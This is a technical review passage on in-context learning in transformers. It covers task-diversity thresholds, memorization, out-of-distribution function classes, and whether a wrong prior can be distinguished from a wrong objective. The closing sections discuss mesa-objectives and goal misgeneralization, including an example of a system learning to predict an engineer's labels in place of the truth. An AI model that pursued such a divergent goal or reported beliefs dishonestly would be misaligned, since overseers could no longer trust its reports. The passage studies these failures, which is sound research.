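The two sets of measurements are compatible. Raventós and colleagues tracked the distance to ridge regression, while Wurgaft and colleagues based their objection on relative distance. Suppose the two predictors are 1 apart, and a network's distance from ridge regression falls from 0.5 to 0.3 while its distance from dMMSE falls from 1.0 to 0.7. The network is now closer to both, but its relative distance has risen from 0.25 to 0.30, which counts as a move toward memorizing. A rising relative distance therefore doesn't show that the network has begun to lose the general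 method.

The two papers' lists of training tasks also differ in length. Wurgaft and colleagues treat the threshold as reached if generalization lasts through a reasonable amount of training, whereas Raventós and colleagues define it by the effect of more data. By the second definition, 512 tasks are well below the threshold even for Raventós and colleagues' small network, so a later turn away from generalization would not be surprising. Wurgaft and colleagues used longer prompts and less noise, so the numbers do not carry over exactly. But they did not test the claim at the list lengths for which Raventós and colleagues made it.

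The growth rates also don't conflict, because they describe different moments in training. The exponent of 0.47 is for when a network first starts to move away from ridge regression. The faster-than-proportional growth that Wurgaft and colleagues predict is for the later moment when the memorizing predictor becomes dominant. A network could start to move away early and still take very long to reach that later moment.

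The choice of learning rate complicates both sides of the dispute. With a constant rate, some of Wurgaft and colleagues' networks leveled off before they reached the memorizing predictor. Gradually lowering the rate brought some of them closer to it, but not reliably. In regression, this worked when the rate took 500 steps to rise to its peak at the start of training and failed when it took 5,000. A network can therefore stop between the two predictors because of how it was trained, so stopping there is weak evidence that the tasks set a boundary.

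*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) avoids this complication by analyzing training in infinitely small steps. In a ten-dimensional problem, the test loss rose during training when the diversity was 10 and fell throughout when it was 100. However, the low-diversity model memorized its training prompts, which the networks in the other experiments could not do because they rarely saw a prompt twice.

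The threshold is a real boundary for networks trained on up to a billion prompts, but nobody has shown that it would last indefinitely. It might, because Gibson and colleagues trace a lasting boundary in their Markov-chain networks to limited capacity. The difference between the small and the standard transformer in regression also suggests that any permanent boundary would depend on the network as well as the tasks.

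### Why a longer list helps

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* gives the most detailed argument for a delay. In it, Turnbull and Simon study kernel regression on the same problem. Kernel regression predicts the answer to a new prompt by combining the answers to training prompts, with weights that depend on a fixed measure of similarity. It has no circuits that could form or compete. Its predictions can be written as a sum of polynomial terms in the numbers of the prompt, and it learns terms of higher degree as it gets more data.

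It first learns to apply the average training task to every query. Next comes a term of degree three, which for a list with an average of zero is proportional to

Σⱼ yⱼ (xⱼ·xk)

This is the same sum that one step of gradient descent produces, and it roughly approximates ridge regression. For a prompt with L examples in d dimensions, it recovers an average of L/(L + d + 1) of the true vector, or 63% with 15 examples in 8 dimensions. The terms that pull the answer toward the vectors on the list have higher degrees, so kernel regression learns them last. In this account, ridge regression is approximately an unfinished version of dMMSE, and a learner that solves new tasks is underfitting its training data. With enough data, the learner will always memorize a finite list. For one small problem with 16 tasks, Turnbull and Simon predicted how learning would progress up to a trillion prompts and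 confirmed the prediction by experiment up to 50,000.

The account also explains why long lists help. The degree-three term depends mainly on the average and spread of the training vectors, while the memorizing terms depend on finer statistics, such as skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) and kurtosis (how heavy its tails are compared with a normal distribution). In a normal distribution, these finer statistics are zero once the effects of the average and spread are removed. In a short list they differ from zero by chance, and in a long list they are closer to zero, which leaves less signal for the memorizing terms.

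If this is right, a short list of well-chosen vectors should also work. Turnbull and Simon chose four training vectors in three dimensions that averaged zero and varied equally in all directions. A network with only its last layer trained solved new tasks almost perfectly, and it had not started to memorize after a billion prompts.

Turnbull and Simon then trained twelve-layer transformers on lists of 256 tasks in the standard 8 dimensions. All the lists had the same average and spread. With ordinary normal draws, the network approached ridge regression and later memorized. With a symmetric list whose kurtosis had been reduced to 30% of its original value, the network memorized later. With a symmetric list that had zero kurtosis, it stayed near ridge regression for the whole run. The ordinary list was not symmetric, so comparing it with the others mixes two changes, but the two symmetric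 lists differ mainly in kurtosis. Turnbull and Simon conclude that how closely the tasks resemble a normal distribution matters, not how many there are. The experiment shows at least that the number of tasks alone does not determine when a transformer memorizes.

Kernel regression shows transience even though it has no competing mechanisms. This weakens the case for such mechanisms, because transience had been the main evidence for them. The circuits that Gibson and colleagues traced are still direct evidence, but a network that loses an ability during training does not necessarily contain two competing circuits.

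### How much of the task space training covers

A training set can contain many tasks and still leave out a whole region of the task space. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard and colleagues trained transformers on tasks defined by ten-dimensional vectors of length 1, so every task was a point on a sphere. They drew an unlimited supply of training tasks from a cap around one pole and varied the cap's half-angle from 15° to 180° (the whole sphere). They tested each network on tasks from narrow bands at increasing distances from the pole.

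Without noise, networks trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well inside the cap and increasingly badly outside it. From about 120° on, they did equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole. The change came at about 135° when the noise variance was 0.25, and also when the network had to predict only whether w·x was positive.

In ten dimensions, a cap of 120° already contains about 94% of the sphere, and a cap of 135° more than 99%, because most of the sphere lies near its equator. But this share can't determine the transition, because Goddard and colleagues also found it near 120° in three dimensions, where a cap of that size contains only 75% of the sphere. The transition was also near this angle in networks with two, three and ten layers.

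Goddard and colleagues compare the networks with the best Bayesian estimator for tasks in the cap. The estimator's output is an average of vectors on the cap, and an average of points on a curved surface usually lies beneath it. The estimate must therefore lie in the cap's convex hull, the solid region that contains all such averages, but it need not lie on the cap itself. Goddard and colleagues incorrectly state that it must, and conclude that for a task outside the cap the estimator can do no better than the closest point on it.

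For a task at the opposite pole and a cap with half-angle φ, the smallest possible squared errors are

on the cap: 2(1 + cos φ)

in its convex hull: (1 + cos φ)²

At 120°, the smallest possible error is 1 in the cap and 0.25 in its hull. Goddard and colleagues count a network as generalizing well if its error is below 0.04, which is 1% of the maximum of 4. A network that passes this test at 120° still does better than any Bayesian estimator limited to the cap, so their conclusion holds. At 150°, however, the smallest error in the hull is only 0.018, so passing the test no longer proves a departure from Bayesian inference. At 45°, where Goddard and colleagues report the first signs of generalization outside the cap, the correction lowers the limit from 3.41 to 2.91, so a network that narrowly beat the old limit might not beat the new one.

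A second test, which avoids the problem, used tasks whose vectors were shorter than 1. Networks trained on caps of at least 45° solved these too. If the true vector points in a familiar direction but has length 0.5, a Bayesian certain that every task vector has length 1 will instead settle near a vector of length 1, however many examples there are.

These departures increase the networks' error much less than those in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues. Without noise, ten examples are normally enough to determine a ten-dimensional vector exactly, so knowing the cap can improve only the first ten of the fifty predictions in each prompt. If the cap covers nearly the whole sphere, it improves them only slightly. On narrow caps, where this knowledge helps more, the networks did use it, and with few examples they beat ordinary least squares. On a broad cap, the restricted and general solutions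 have nearly the same training loss, so it is less surprising that the network learns the general one there than that it does so with a finite list of tasks.

To see how the breadth and number of training tasks interact, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 networks, four for each combination of twelve cap angles and ten numbers of tasks from 4 to 2,048. With few tasks, the networks failed on new tasks even inside the cap. When the cap was broad, this was probably because the tasks were too thinly spread. With many tasks from a narrow cap, the networks solved new tasks inside the cap but not outside it. They solved tasks everywhere only when trained on many tasks from a broad cap. A network's success on new tasks from the training region therefore does not show that it will solve tasks from outside that region.

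### When training on the intended tasks is not best

It seems natural to draw the training tasks from the same distribution as the intended ones. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, show that this is not always best. They analyze a simplified linear attention layer and derive its test error exactly for very large problems. The training vectors come from a normal distribution with covariance C_train, which specifies how much tasks vary in each direction, and the test vectors from one with covariance C_test. The error has one part that depends on how well the two match,

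misalignment error = (1/d) tr(C_test K)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The matrix K depends on the training distribution, the number of tasks, the length of the prompts and the noise. It assigns low values to directions in which the training tasks vary a lot and high values to those in which they vary little.

Replacing K with the inverse of C_train gives a simpler measure that illustrates the idea. Suppose the training tasks have variances of 1.8 and 0.2 in two directions. The measure is 1 if the test tasks have the same variances. If the test tasks' total variance of 2 lies entirely in the first direction, the measure falls to 0.56, and if it lies entirely in the second, the measure rises to 5. So the easiest test distribution for a given network is concentrated in the direction it learned best, rather than matching the distribution it trained on.

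Letey and colleagues studied the more practical question of which training distribution suits a given test. They considered tasks in 100 dimensions whose variance falls from one direction to the next as a power law. With few training tasks, the error was lower when the variance fell more steeply in training than in the test. The layer can't learn every direction from a small sample, so it did better by learning the most important ones well. With more tasks the advantage faded, and when the variance fell too steeply, training left out directions that the test required.

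Adding training tasks could increase the error when the test emphasized directions that were weak in training. A larger set of tasks represents the training distribution more accurately, but this is of little use when the test distribution is different.

The layer in this analysis is too simple to memorize a list because, as Turnbull and Simon point out, linear attention can't express dMMSE. The result therefore can't explain the reversal or settle whether the threshold is permanent. The result does seem to hold beyond linear attention, since the same misalignment measure ranked test distributions by difficulty with a rank correlation of 0.99 in a two-layer transformer with softmax attention. A network can therefore do badly on the intended tasks because they emphasize directions that were rare in training, even if it never memorized a list and every intended task was possible under its training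 distribution.

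## Whether behavior on unseen function classes is competent or broken

Almost all the new regression tasks so far were linear, so a network that had learned ridge regression could solve them. A function class is a set of functions with the same form, such as all linear functions of 20 inputs. Other researchers have tested networks on function classes that never occurred in training, such as quadratic functions after training on linear ones. No choice of w makes a linear function quadratic, so a network that can only fit linear functions must get these prompts wrong.

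The kind of error matters when judging whether a network has a divergent objective. A network that gives the best linear fit to a quadratic prompt is still competently doing the task it learned in training. If its answers match no sensible fit, or no longer depend on the examples, the error is a capability failure.

### Choosing among familiar classes

A network can learn several function classes and identify from the prompt which one applies. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained transformers with 9.5 million weights on mixtures of classes, drawing each training prompt from a single class. The classes included dense linear functions, in which all 20 coefficients are nonzero, and sparse ones, in which only 2 are. They also included cosine waves of a single input and small ReLU networks,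 which multiply the inputs by random weights, replace negative results with zero and add up the results. The outputs contained no noise.

After training on equal shares of dense and sparse functions, the network did about as well on each class as a network trained on that class alone. The comparison used 16 examples, too few to determine 20 coefficients, so knowing the class mattered. Networks trained on only one of the two classes did badly on the other. Mixtures of dense linear functions and ReLU networks gave similar results, and Panwar and colleagues found the same in mixtures of two or three classes, some of which included decision trees. A sufficiently large network seems to lose almost no accuracy by having to choose the right class. Yadlowsky and colleagues' smaller networks, with 0.2 and 1.2 million weights, did clearly worse on sparse prompts.

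Yadlowsky and colleagues then took the network trained on both dense and sparse functions and tested it on functions with every possible number of nonzero coefficients. When the function was very sparse or very dense, the network's predictions were nearly identical to those of the network trained only on that class. At about 4 nonzero coefficients, its predictions differed from those of both single-class networks, and the researchers describe them as something in between.

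Exact inference would not produce a blend here, because without noise a candidate vector must reproduce all 16 outputs exactly, and no vector with only 2 nonzero coefficients can do so when the true one has 4. The sparse class therefore has zero posterior probability, and the best predictor treats the function as dense. The network may be giving weight to sparse vectors that fit only roughly.

### Sums of lines and waves

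Yadlowsky and colleagues tested whether the in-between predictions meant that networks can combine the function classes they know. They trained a network on cosine waves and straight lines through the origin, then gave it examples from weighted sums of a line and a wave. Its predictions were reasonable when either part dominated the sum, but erratic and largely unrelated to the examples when both contributed substantially. A network trained only on lines responded to such prompts in a more orderly way, roughly predicting the line of best fit.

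The view that the learner infers correctly from its training tasks makes no prediction for these sums. A line through zero has one unknown, its slope, and a wave has two, its height and frequency. After a few noise-free examples from a sum, no line and no wave fits exactly. Every training function then has a likelihood of zero, and Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. (Yadlowsky and colleagues report similar results with noise, which would make the posterior well defined.)

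Waves with extreme frequencies differ because they were possible in training. Training frequencies came from a distribution with a mean of 1, and at most about 100 of the billion training prompts had frequencies below 0.01 or above 5. The networks predicted waves with moderately rare frequencies well but failed as the frequencies became more extreme. Identifying a rare task takes only a little more evidence than identifying a common one, and three noise-free examples are normally enough to determine a wave's height and frequency, so a learner that inferred correctly would have succeeded. The failure looks like the one on remote linear tasks in Azizian and Hasan's experiments, where the networks seemed to approximate the best predictor well only where training prompts were common.

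### Fitting the wrong class well

In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found more orderly errors. They trained separate networks on linear functions, quadratic functions (weighted sums of the squared inputs) and ReLU networks, all with 20 inputs and no noise. They then tested each network on all three classes with up to 100 examples per prompt. For comparison, they used gradient descent to fit a model from the network's own training class to the same examples. On a quadratic prompt, for instance, they compared the network trained on linear functions with a linear model fitted to that prompt.

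With enough examples, each network's error on an unfamiliar class came close to that of the fitted model. For quadratic functions, this result can't distinguish a network that fits a linear function perfectly from one that ignores the examples and always answers zero, because both would have the same error on long prompts. The inputs came from a standard normal distribution, so a quadratic function of this form has no correlation with any of its inputs, and the best linear fit approaches zero everywhere as the prompt gets longer. Functions computed by ReLU networks provide a better test, because a linear function can account for about half of their mean squared output.

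Stronger evidence comes from the middle of the error curves. On unfamiliar classes, the error of the networks trained on linear and quadratic functions peaked at exactly 20 examples, the number of inputs. Least squares has the same peak. With 20 examples and 20 coefficients, exactly one set of coefficients fits all the outputs, and least squares must return it even if the true function is not linear. The part of the output that no linear function can express then distorts the coefficients, sometimes enormously.

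The case of a single input shows why. Suppose a line through zero has to fit one example, and the output is 0.5 away from where the best line would put it. At x = 1 this shifts the slope by 0.5, but at x = 0.1 it shifts the slope by 5. With 20 inputs and 20 examples, there is usually some direction in which the inputs hardly vary, and the error in that direction grows in the same way. With fewer examples, many vectors fit, and the smallest of them avoids such extremes. With more, no vector fits exactly and the distortions partly average out. If the inexpressible part behaves like independent noise with variance τ², its contribution to the expected squared error with n examples and d inputs is

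τ²n / (d − n − 1) for n < d − 1

τ²d / (n − d − 1) for n > d + 1

For d = 20, this gives 1.1τ² at 10 examples, 18τ² at 18, 20τ² at 22, 1.05τ² at 40 and 0.25τ² at 100. In between, at 19 to 21 examples, the expected value is infinite. (The inexpressible part of a quadratic function depends on the inputs, so the formula is only a rough guide to Wang and colleagues' curves.)

A network that always answered zero or answered at random would show no peak in its error. On linear prompts even least squares has no peak, because it can express the function exactly and its error falls to zero at 20 examples. Ridge regression adjusted for noisy outputs would largely suppress the peak. The peak therefore suggests that the network fits each prompt as if it came from a noiseless linear function, like those it was trained on. Wang and colleagues go too far in calling the pattern unique to linear regression,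 since other models can also peak where the number of examples matches the number of adjustable coefficients. But a fit with 20 coefficients predicts a peak at 20 examples, which is hard to explain otherwise.

The network's behavior agrees with exact inference only up to 20 examples. In that range, some linear function fits all the examples, and the posterior mean is the smallest vector that does, which also has the peak. From 21 examples on, no linear function fits a quadratic prompt, so the posterior is undefined. The network still behaved much like a least-squares fit, which gives an answer for any prompt, including those that the network's training distribution rules out.

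### A preference for the family that fits

Wang and colleagues also trained a network on all three classes and tested it on four new ones: functions with cubes, functions with square roots, sums of linear and quadratic functions, and networks with a smooth S-shaped function in place of the ReLU. It came close to whichever single-class network did best. They conclude that in-context learners select the training class with the lowest error even when none of the classes is right. However, in an earlier version of the paper, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) report that the network trained only on ReLU functions did best on all four. A network that treated every unfamiliar prompt as a ReLU function would therefore also have come close to the best single-class network, without selecting a class by its error.

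They support the conclusion with a theorem about linear functions. The training tasks come from several families. Each family has a typical vector, around which its task vectors scatter normally with variance σ_w², and a typical average input. The outputs have noise with variance σ_y². Ziqian Lin and Kangwook Lee had already shown that the best predictor for such data is a blend of one estimate per family, and that the weights of any two families α and β change with the prompt as follows:

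odds of α to β after the prompt = odds before × exp(Ψ_μ + Ψ_w)

Ψ_μ measures how much closer the prompt's inputs are to α's typical input than to β's. Ψ_w measures how much better α's typical vector fits the outputs than β's does. By the theorem, Ψ_w is nonnegative whenever α's typical vector has a lower mean squared error on the examples than β's, whatever function produced the outputs.

The proof relies on three assumptions about the prompt, which Wang and colleagues call mild. One of them can hardly ever hold, because it requires the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix xxᵀ to be at least 1 for each example input x. When x has more than one component, that eigenvalue is 0, since xxᵀ maps every vector perpendicular to x to zero. Another requires the average of xxᵀ over the prompt to be the identity matrix, meaning the inputs vary equally in all directions. The third is a technical inequality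 that links the inputs and outputs.

The conclusion does not depend on the impossible assumption. If the average of xxᵀ is the identity matrix, Bayes' rule gives

Ψ_w = (S_β − S_α) / (2(σ_y² + Tσ_w²))

where T is the number of examples and S_α is the sum of the squared errors that α's typical vector makes on them. This is positive whenever α fits better. If the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, the family with the larger error can gain weight instead, because the scatter of tasks within a family may account for most of that error.

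For reasonably even inputs, the best possible predictor for a mixture of linear families does have this preference. The theorem doesn't show that a transformer chooses between linear, quadratic and ReLU functions in the same way. Wang and colleagues' numerical check took its outputs from a ReLU network, but it used the formula for the best possible predictor rather than a trained transformer.

### New labels for familiar functions

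Language models can classify text even when the prompt replaces labels such as "positive" and "negative" with meaningless words, which looks like learning a new task from scratch. Wang and colleagues built an artificial version in which the network has to find a hidden linear function, w·x, and then attach an arbitrary label to the result. For each input x, the task multiplies w·x by 0.4, rounds down to a whole number and adds an offset s, which is the same throughout the prompt. The label is the vector at the resulting position in a long list of random vectors.

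Changing the offset replaces all the labels but doesn't change how the inputs are grouped. A network can therefore solve the task by estimating w, finding an example in the same group as the query and copying its label. Wang and colleagues trained networks on offsets from 100 up to either 200, 1,000 or 2,000, then tested them on offsets between 3,000 and 3,100, where every label was new. Networks trained on wider ranges handled the new labels better.

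They then replaced the linear function with a quadratic one. The networks failed, even when trained on a wider range of labels, although the prompts usually contained an example with the correct label. To copy that label, a network must identify the examples that resemble the query, and a network that has learned to group inputs by a linear function will copy from the wrong ones. The networks could handle new labels, but only when the inputs were grouped by a familiar rule.

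### What one trained combination adds

*Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes success within a type of problem from success across types. The basic problem is to fit a single wave, such as φ sin x or φ cos 2x, where φ varies between prompts. More complex problems add or multiply two or more of these waves, or use the output of one as the input of another.

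One network was trained on five single waves (sin x, cos x, sin 2x, cos 2x and sin 3x). Another was trained for the same amount, but with sin 3x replaced by sums of sin x and sin 2x. Both learned the single waves almost perfectly. On six other kinds of sum that neither network had trained on, with 31 to 40 examples in the prompt, the average squared error was 0.051 for the first network and 0.0017 for the second. Training on one kind of sum therefore reduced the error on the others by a factor of about 30.

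The exception was the sum of sin x and cos x, on which the network trained only on single waves did slightly better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two functions are very similar. More precisely, any weighted sum of the two is itself a single wave with the same frequency, shifted sideways, so the network had less to combine. The same is true of sin 2x and cos 2x, and that network's error on their sum was its second lowest across all the sums.

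Training on one combination helped less with products, but training on more helped further. None of the networks had trained on the product of sin x and cos 2x. The error on it was 0.023 after training on no products, 0.0076 after training on one, 0.0066 on two and 0.0022 on four. Zhang and colleagues again kept the total amount of training constant. Feeding one wave into another was harder still, which they attribute to the inner wave changing the distribution of inputs to the outer one.

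These results change how to read the failure that Yadlowsky and colleagues reported on sums of lines and waves, because they show that a transformer can fit sums in context. A network trained only on the separate parts is not rewarded for learning to add them, but including one kind of sum in the training data apparently teaches it a procedure that works for other kinds.

### When attention stops telling examples apart

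All these experiments used new functions but drew their inputs from the training distribution. Changing the input distribution can cause a different kind of failure. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives exactly how this happens in a transformer with one softmax attention layer.

In their setting, every input is one of K perpendicular vectors of length 1, called features. The output is w·x without noise, with a new random w in each prompt, and each feature occurs equally often. The layer can solve the task by looking up an earlier example with the same feature as the query and copying its output. Its prediction is a weighted average of the example outputs, and the weights depend on a score for each pair of an example feature u′ and a query feature u. After training, the score is

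c (u′ᵀVVᵀu − (u′·v̄)(u·v̄))

The columns of V are the training features, v̄ is their sum divided by √K, and c is positive and grows as training reduces the error. The first term compares only the parts of u′ and u that lie in the span of the training features. The second term removes what u′ and u share with the average training feature. Softmax converts the scores into weights.

If the test features are perpendicular to all the training features, both terms are zero. All the scores are then equal, and the prediction is the plain average of the outputs in the prompt, whatever the query. The same happens within the original space if the query equals v̄. In both cases the expected squared error is 1 − 1/K, or 0.75 with four features, compared with 1 for always answering zero.

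Rotating the input features can ruin the layer's prediction for one query and barely affect another. Suppose the training features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and we rotate them by 45 degrees to get (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2. If w = (3, 1), the outputs for the new features are 2.83 and −1.41. The query (1, 1)/√2 equals v̄, so the layer gives both examples the same weight and predicts 0.71 instead of 2.83. For the query (−1, 1)/√2, the difference between the two scores is c, as it was in training, so the layer predicts almost exactly the correct value, −1.41.

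The proof covers only a single layer and this lookup task. Deng and colleagues saw the two error patterns that their theory predicts in a small transformer with several layers, but deeper networks could also fail in other ways. In ordinary regression, for example, Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) found in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* that all their transformers had "boundary values", limits that the predictions approach but do not pass. Training on a wider range of values moved the limits outward but made the predictions less precise. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* reports the same behavior with polynomials, where the predictions settle at fixed limits as the inputs grow beyond the training range, whatever the examples in the prompt.

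Least squares has no such limits. If w = 3, it predicts 30 for an input of 10 and 3,000 for an input of 1,000. Naim and colleagues therefore dispute that transformers carry out linear regression at all, and *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites another study that reaches a similar conclusion from failures on shifted prompts. These findings can be compatible with the peak at 20 examples, because Wang and colleagues changed the function but not the inputs. A network may behave like least squares for inputs of ordinary size and stop doing so for much larger ones, since nothing in its training penalized the difference.

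### Why more linear tasks don't help

Varied training had let networks solve linear tasks they had never seen. Wang and colleagues asked whether it would also help with other function classes. They trained networks on 1,000 to 1,000,000 linear vectors, well beyond the threshold that Raventós and colleagues had found, and tested them on quadratic functions and ReLU networks. Training on more vectors brought no improvement. They think this refutes the claim that diverse training takes a network beyond Bayesian inference.

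But Raventós and colleagues claimed that diversity helps on new vectors drawn from the same distribution as the training list. Longer lists moved their networks toward ridge regression, which does not work on quadratic functions, so even a network that had learned it perfectly would fail Wang and colleagues' test. Wang and colleagues' result limits how far the benefit of diversity extends, but it does not contradict the original finding.

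Goddard and colleagues' finding that networks generalize beyond the spherical cap fits the same explanation, since tasks near the opposite pole are still linear. Success on unseen tasks thus depends on whether the network's learned procedure also works for them. Training on more linear tasks favors a more general procedure for linear functions, but Zhang and colleagues had to add a different kind of task to extend the network to sums of waves.

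With enough variety of the right kind in training, a transformer can even learn to take the function class as an input. In *In-Context Learning with Hypothesis-Class Guidance*, Lin, Bharti and Lee (2025) began each prompt with a description of a finite set of candidate functions, followed by examples from one of them. Their transformers succeeded with sets they had never seen. Training had required them to use the candidates given in the prompt, so a new set was another instance of the task they had learned.

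### Sorting the errors

The clearest cases of competent misdirection are the networks that Wang and colleagues trained on linear and quadratic functions. An experimenter can name the old task and calculate in advance that a network still doing it should have its largest error at 20 examples. The evidence would be stronger if Wang and colleagues had also compared predictions prompt by prompt. The evidence is weaker for the network trained on ReLU functions. Its error matched that of a fitted ReLU network, but ReLU networks can approximate many functions, and the error had no distinctive peak. Yadlowsky and colleagues' network trained only on lines also counts as competent misdirection, because it found roughly the best line for a prompt that no line could fit.

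The failures on extreme frequencies and beyond the boundary values are breakdowns, because in both cases the prompt contained enough information for a good answer and the networks did not use it. On sums of a line and a wave, the network trained on both classes probably broke down too. It had learned to fit lines, so it could have predicted the line of best fit, but its predictions followed neither a line nor a wave.

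Deng and colleagues' layer shows that a breakdown can be predictable. Given an unfamiliar feature, the layer returns the average of all the outputs, which would have scored badly in training. Their analysis of further training allows a rough version of Shah and colleagues' test, which checks whether a little tuning restores the ability. If the new features are perpendicular to the old ones, tuning has to change the attention scores by the same order of magnitude as the original training did, so by this standard the layer lacks the capability. If the new features are close to the old ones, the scores have to change much less.

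Some results don't show whether the behavior is competent or broken. Yadlowsky and colleagues measured how far the predictions at 4 nonzero coefficients were from those of the dense and sparse networks, but these distances don't establish whether the predictions lay between the two. Comparing the signed differences on each prompt would settle this. In the label experiment, a network that competently applied a linear rule to a quadratic prompt would copy a particular wrong label. Wang and colleagues report only the squared error, so we don't know whether the networks did this or hedged between the labels.

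Zhang and colleagues' network trained only on single waves may be another case of competent misdirection. They remark that on sums, a network typically follows one of the two waves, which would keep the error moderate. Consistent with this, the network's average error was about a third of what random guessing would give. One could check by fitting single waves to the examples and seeing whether the network's predictions match the best fit. Briefly fine-tuning the network on sums would show whether it already had most of the ability it needed. The success of the network that had seen one kind of sum doesn't show this, because Zhang and colleagues trained that network from scratch.

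## Whether a wrong prior can be told from a wrong objective

A competent network can give a wrong answer because of a wrong prior or a wrong objective. If it answers a prompt with w = 3 as though w were 1, it may have a prior that gives no weight to tasks outside its training list, or an objective that only the listed tasks can satisfy. Most of the experiments record only the network's predictions, and a prior and part of an objective can have the same effect on those. When they do, collecting more predictions can't favor either explanation, which statisticians call an identification problem.

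### One predictor with two descriptions

Ridge regression returns the vector w that minimizes

Σⱼ (yⱼ − w·xⱼ)² + σ²‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared entries of w. Setting the gradient to zero gives (XᵀX + σ²I)w = Xᵀy, which is the ridge formula. This derivation needs no prior. The second term is a penalty on long vectors, and a programmer might include it simply because they want small coefficients.

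Now suppose instead that w comes from a standard normal distribution and the noise has variance σ². Apart from a constant, the negative logarithm of the posterior is

(1/2σ²) Σⱼ (yⱼ − w·xⱼ)² + ½‖w‖²

which is the previous expression divided by 2σ². The most probable vector is therefore the ridge estimate, and it is also the posterior mean, because a normal distribution peaks at its mean. So the same predictor can have a penalty in its objective or a normal prior among its beliefs. *Convergence Rates for the Maximum A Posteriori Estimator in PDE-Regression Models* (2024) points out the same double reading for a broader class of estimators.

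Even if we describe the learner in terms of belief, we can't recover the whole belief from its predictions. If the tasks have variance s² instead of 1, the penalty's weight is σ²/s², so a learner that assumes twice the noise variance and twice the task variance makes exactly the same predictions.

The equivalence extends beyond normal priors. Gribonval and Nikolova (2018), in *On bayesian estimation and proximity operators*, report that when the problem is to recover an unknown from a copy with normal noise, the posterior mean under any prior solves some penalized least-squares problem. *Bayesian l₀-regularized Least Squares* (2017) describes how to work out the penalty. For the training list of 1 and −1 and a single example with x = 1, the dMMSE estimate is tanh(y/σ²). The same number minimizes

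(1/2σ²)(y − w)² + ½[(1 + w) log(1 + w) + (1 − w) log(1 − w)] − w²/(2σ²)

over all w between −1 and 1. With y = 0.1 and σ² = 0.25, both calculations give 0.38. Even the memorizing predictor, which looks like a pure case of belief, can thus pass for a learner with an unusual taste in coefficients.

Describing dMMSE by its prior is simpler, though. After n examples with x = 1, the last term of the penalty has to become −nw²/(2σ²), so the supposed preference changes with every example. The belief that w is either 1 or −1 stays the same, as does the penalty in ridge regression. This simplicity is a good reason to describe dMMSE by its prior, but both descriptions lead to the same predictions.

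### Where a divergence can lie

Another way to answer every prompt as an old task is to pick the listed vector with the smallest total squared error. This is ordinary least squares with a restricted search. It agrees with dMMSE only once the examples clearly favor one task, and in the case just given it returns 1 where dMMSE returns 0.38. One can also write the restriction as a penalty that is zero on the list and infinite everywhere else. Conversely, a penalty can become the objective. *A Variational View on Statistical Multiscale Estimation* (2021) rewrites penalized least squares as a constrained problem, which for ridge regression means finding the shortest w among those that fit the examples closely enough. The measure of fit then restricts the search.

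A learner can therefore differ from the intended one in the hypotheses it searches, its measure of fit, or its penalty. For example, it might consider only vectors from a list, minimize absolute instead of squared errors, or pull its estimates too strongly toward zero.

Inner alignment arguments concern the standard a system uses to choose. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches a space of candidates and ranks them by an objective. The mesa-objective is the objective that a learned optimizer uses for this ranking. By this definition, restricting the search to the training list limits the candidates but does not make the objective divergent. A penalty is part of the objective only if the network itself uses it to score candidates.

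Regression involves two measures of fit. One is how well a candidate w fits the examples, and the other is how good an answer to the query is. Only the second corresponds directly to the base objective, because the first reflects a belief about noise, even though a measure of fit seems the clearest case of an objective. dMMSE squares its errors on the examples because the noise is normal. If the noise had a Laplace distribution, correct inference would use absolute errors on the examples, even if training still scored the query by squared error.

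The 2019 paper discusses mistaken beliefs that make an optimizer with the wrong objective behave well. In its example, a cleaning robot's objective is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence, and its model of the world wrongly implies that the dirt it removes ceases to exist. The robot cleans well until its model improves. Hubinger and colleagues call this suboptimality alignment and explicitly exclude an optimizer that has the right objective but makes mistakes. A regression learner that minimizes squared error but assumes the wrong list would belong to the excluded group and, unlike the robot, would behave better with better information.

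"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes the mesa-objective, which the system actually uses, from the behavioral objective, which an ideal observer would infer from its behavior. Predictions can reveal at most a behavioral objective, and they do not identify a single one, because a prior and a penalty in the objective can lead to the same predictions.

### Ambiguous goals

Two recent papers formalize how training can fail to determine a system's goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't observe. In one example, a system learns to label code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's labels. Even if every label in training is right, the system might learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the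 engineer would say. These two goals lead to different labels only when the code has flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice.

They call this goal-environment ambiguity. A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. A training environment is ambiguous between the training objective U and another objective Ũ if both have the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution. The paper then defines goal misgeneralization by two conditions:

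- On the training distributions, the agent is optimal by U.
- On the new distributions, the agent is optimal by some other objective Ũ but does very badly by U.

Friedl and colleagues prove that a training procedure may return an agent that misgeneralizes if the procedure might return any agent that is optimal in training and the environment is ambiguous between U and an Ũ that diverges substantially from U elsewhere. The proof does not establish how likely this is.

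The regression learner fits the definition almost too easily. Let U reward closeness to the true output and Ũ reward closeness to dMMSE's answer. On the training tasks, dMMSE is the best policy by both. On a new task it is still perfect by Ũ and may be terrible by U, so a network that computes dMMSE meets both conditions. But one can always define a Ũ that matches whatever a network outputs. nostalgebraist raised the same difficulty about optimizers. Shah and colleagues guard against this by requiring the supposed goal to be a non-trivial task. Predicting y on the assumption that w is on the list seems to qualify, since one can state it without looking at the network.

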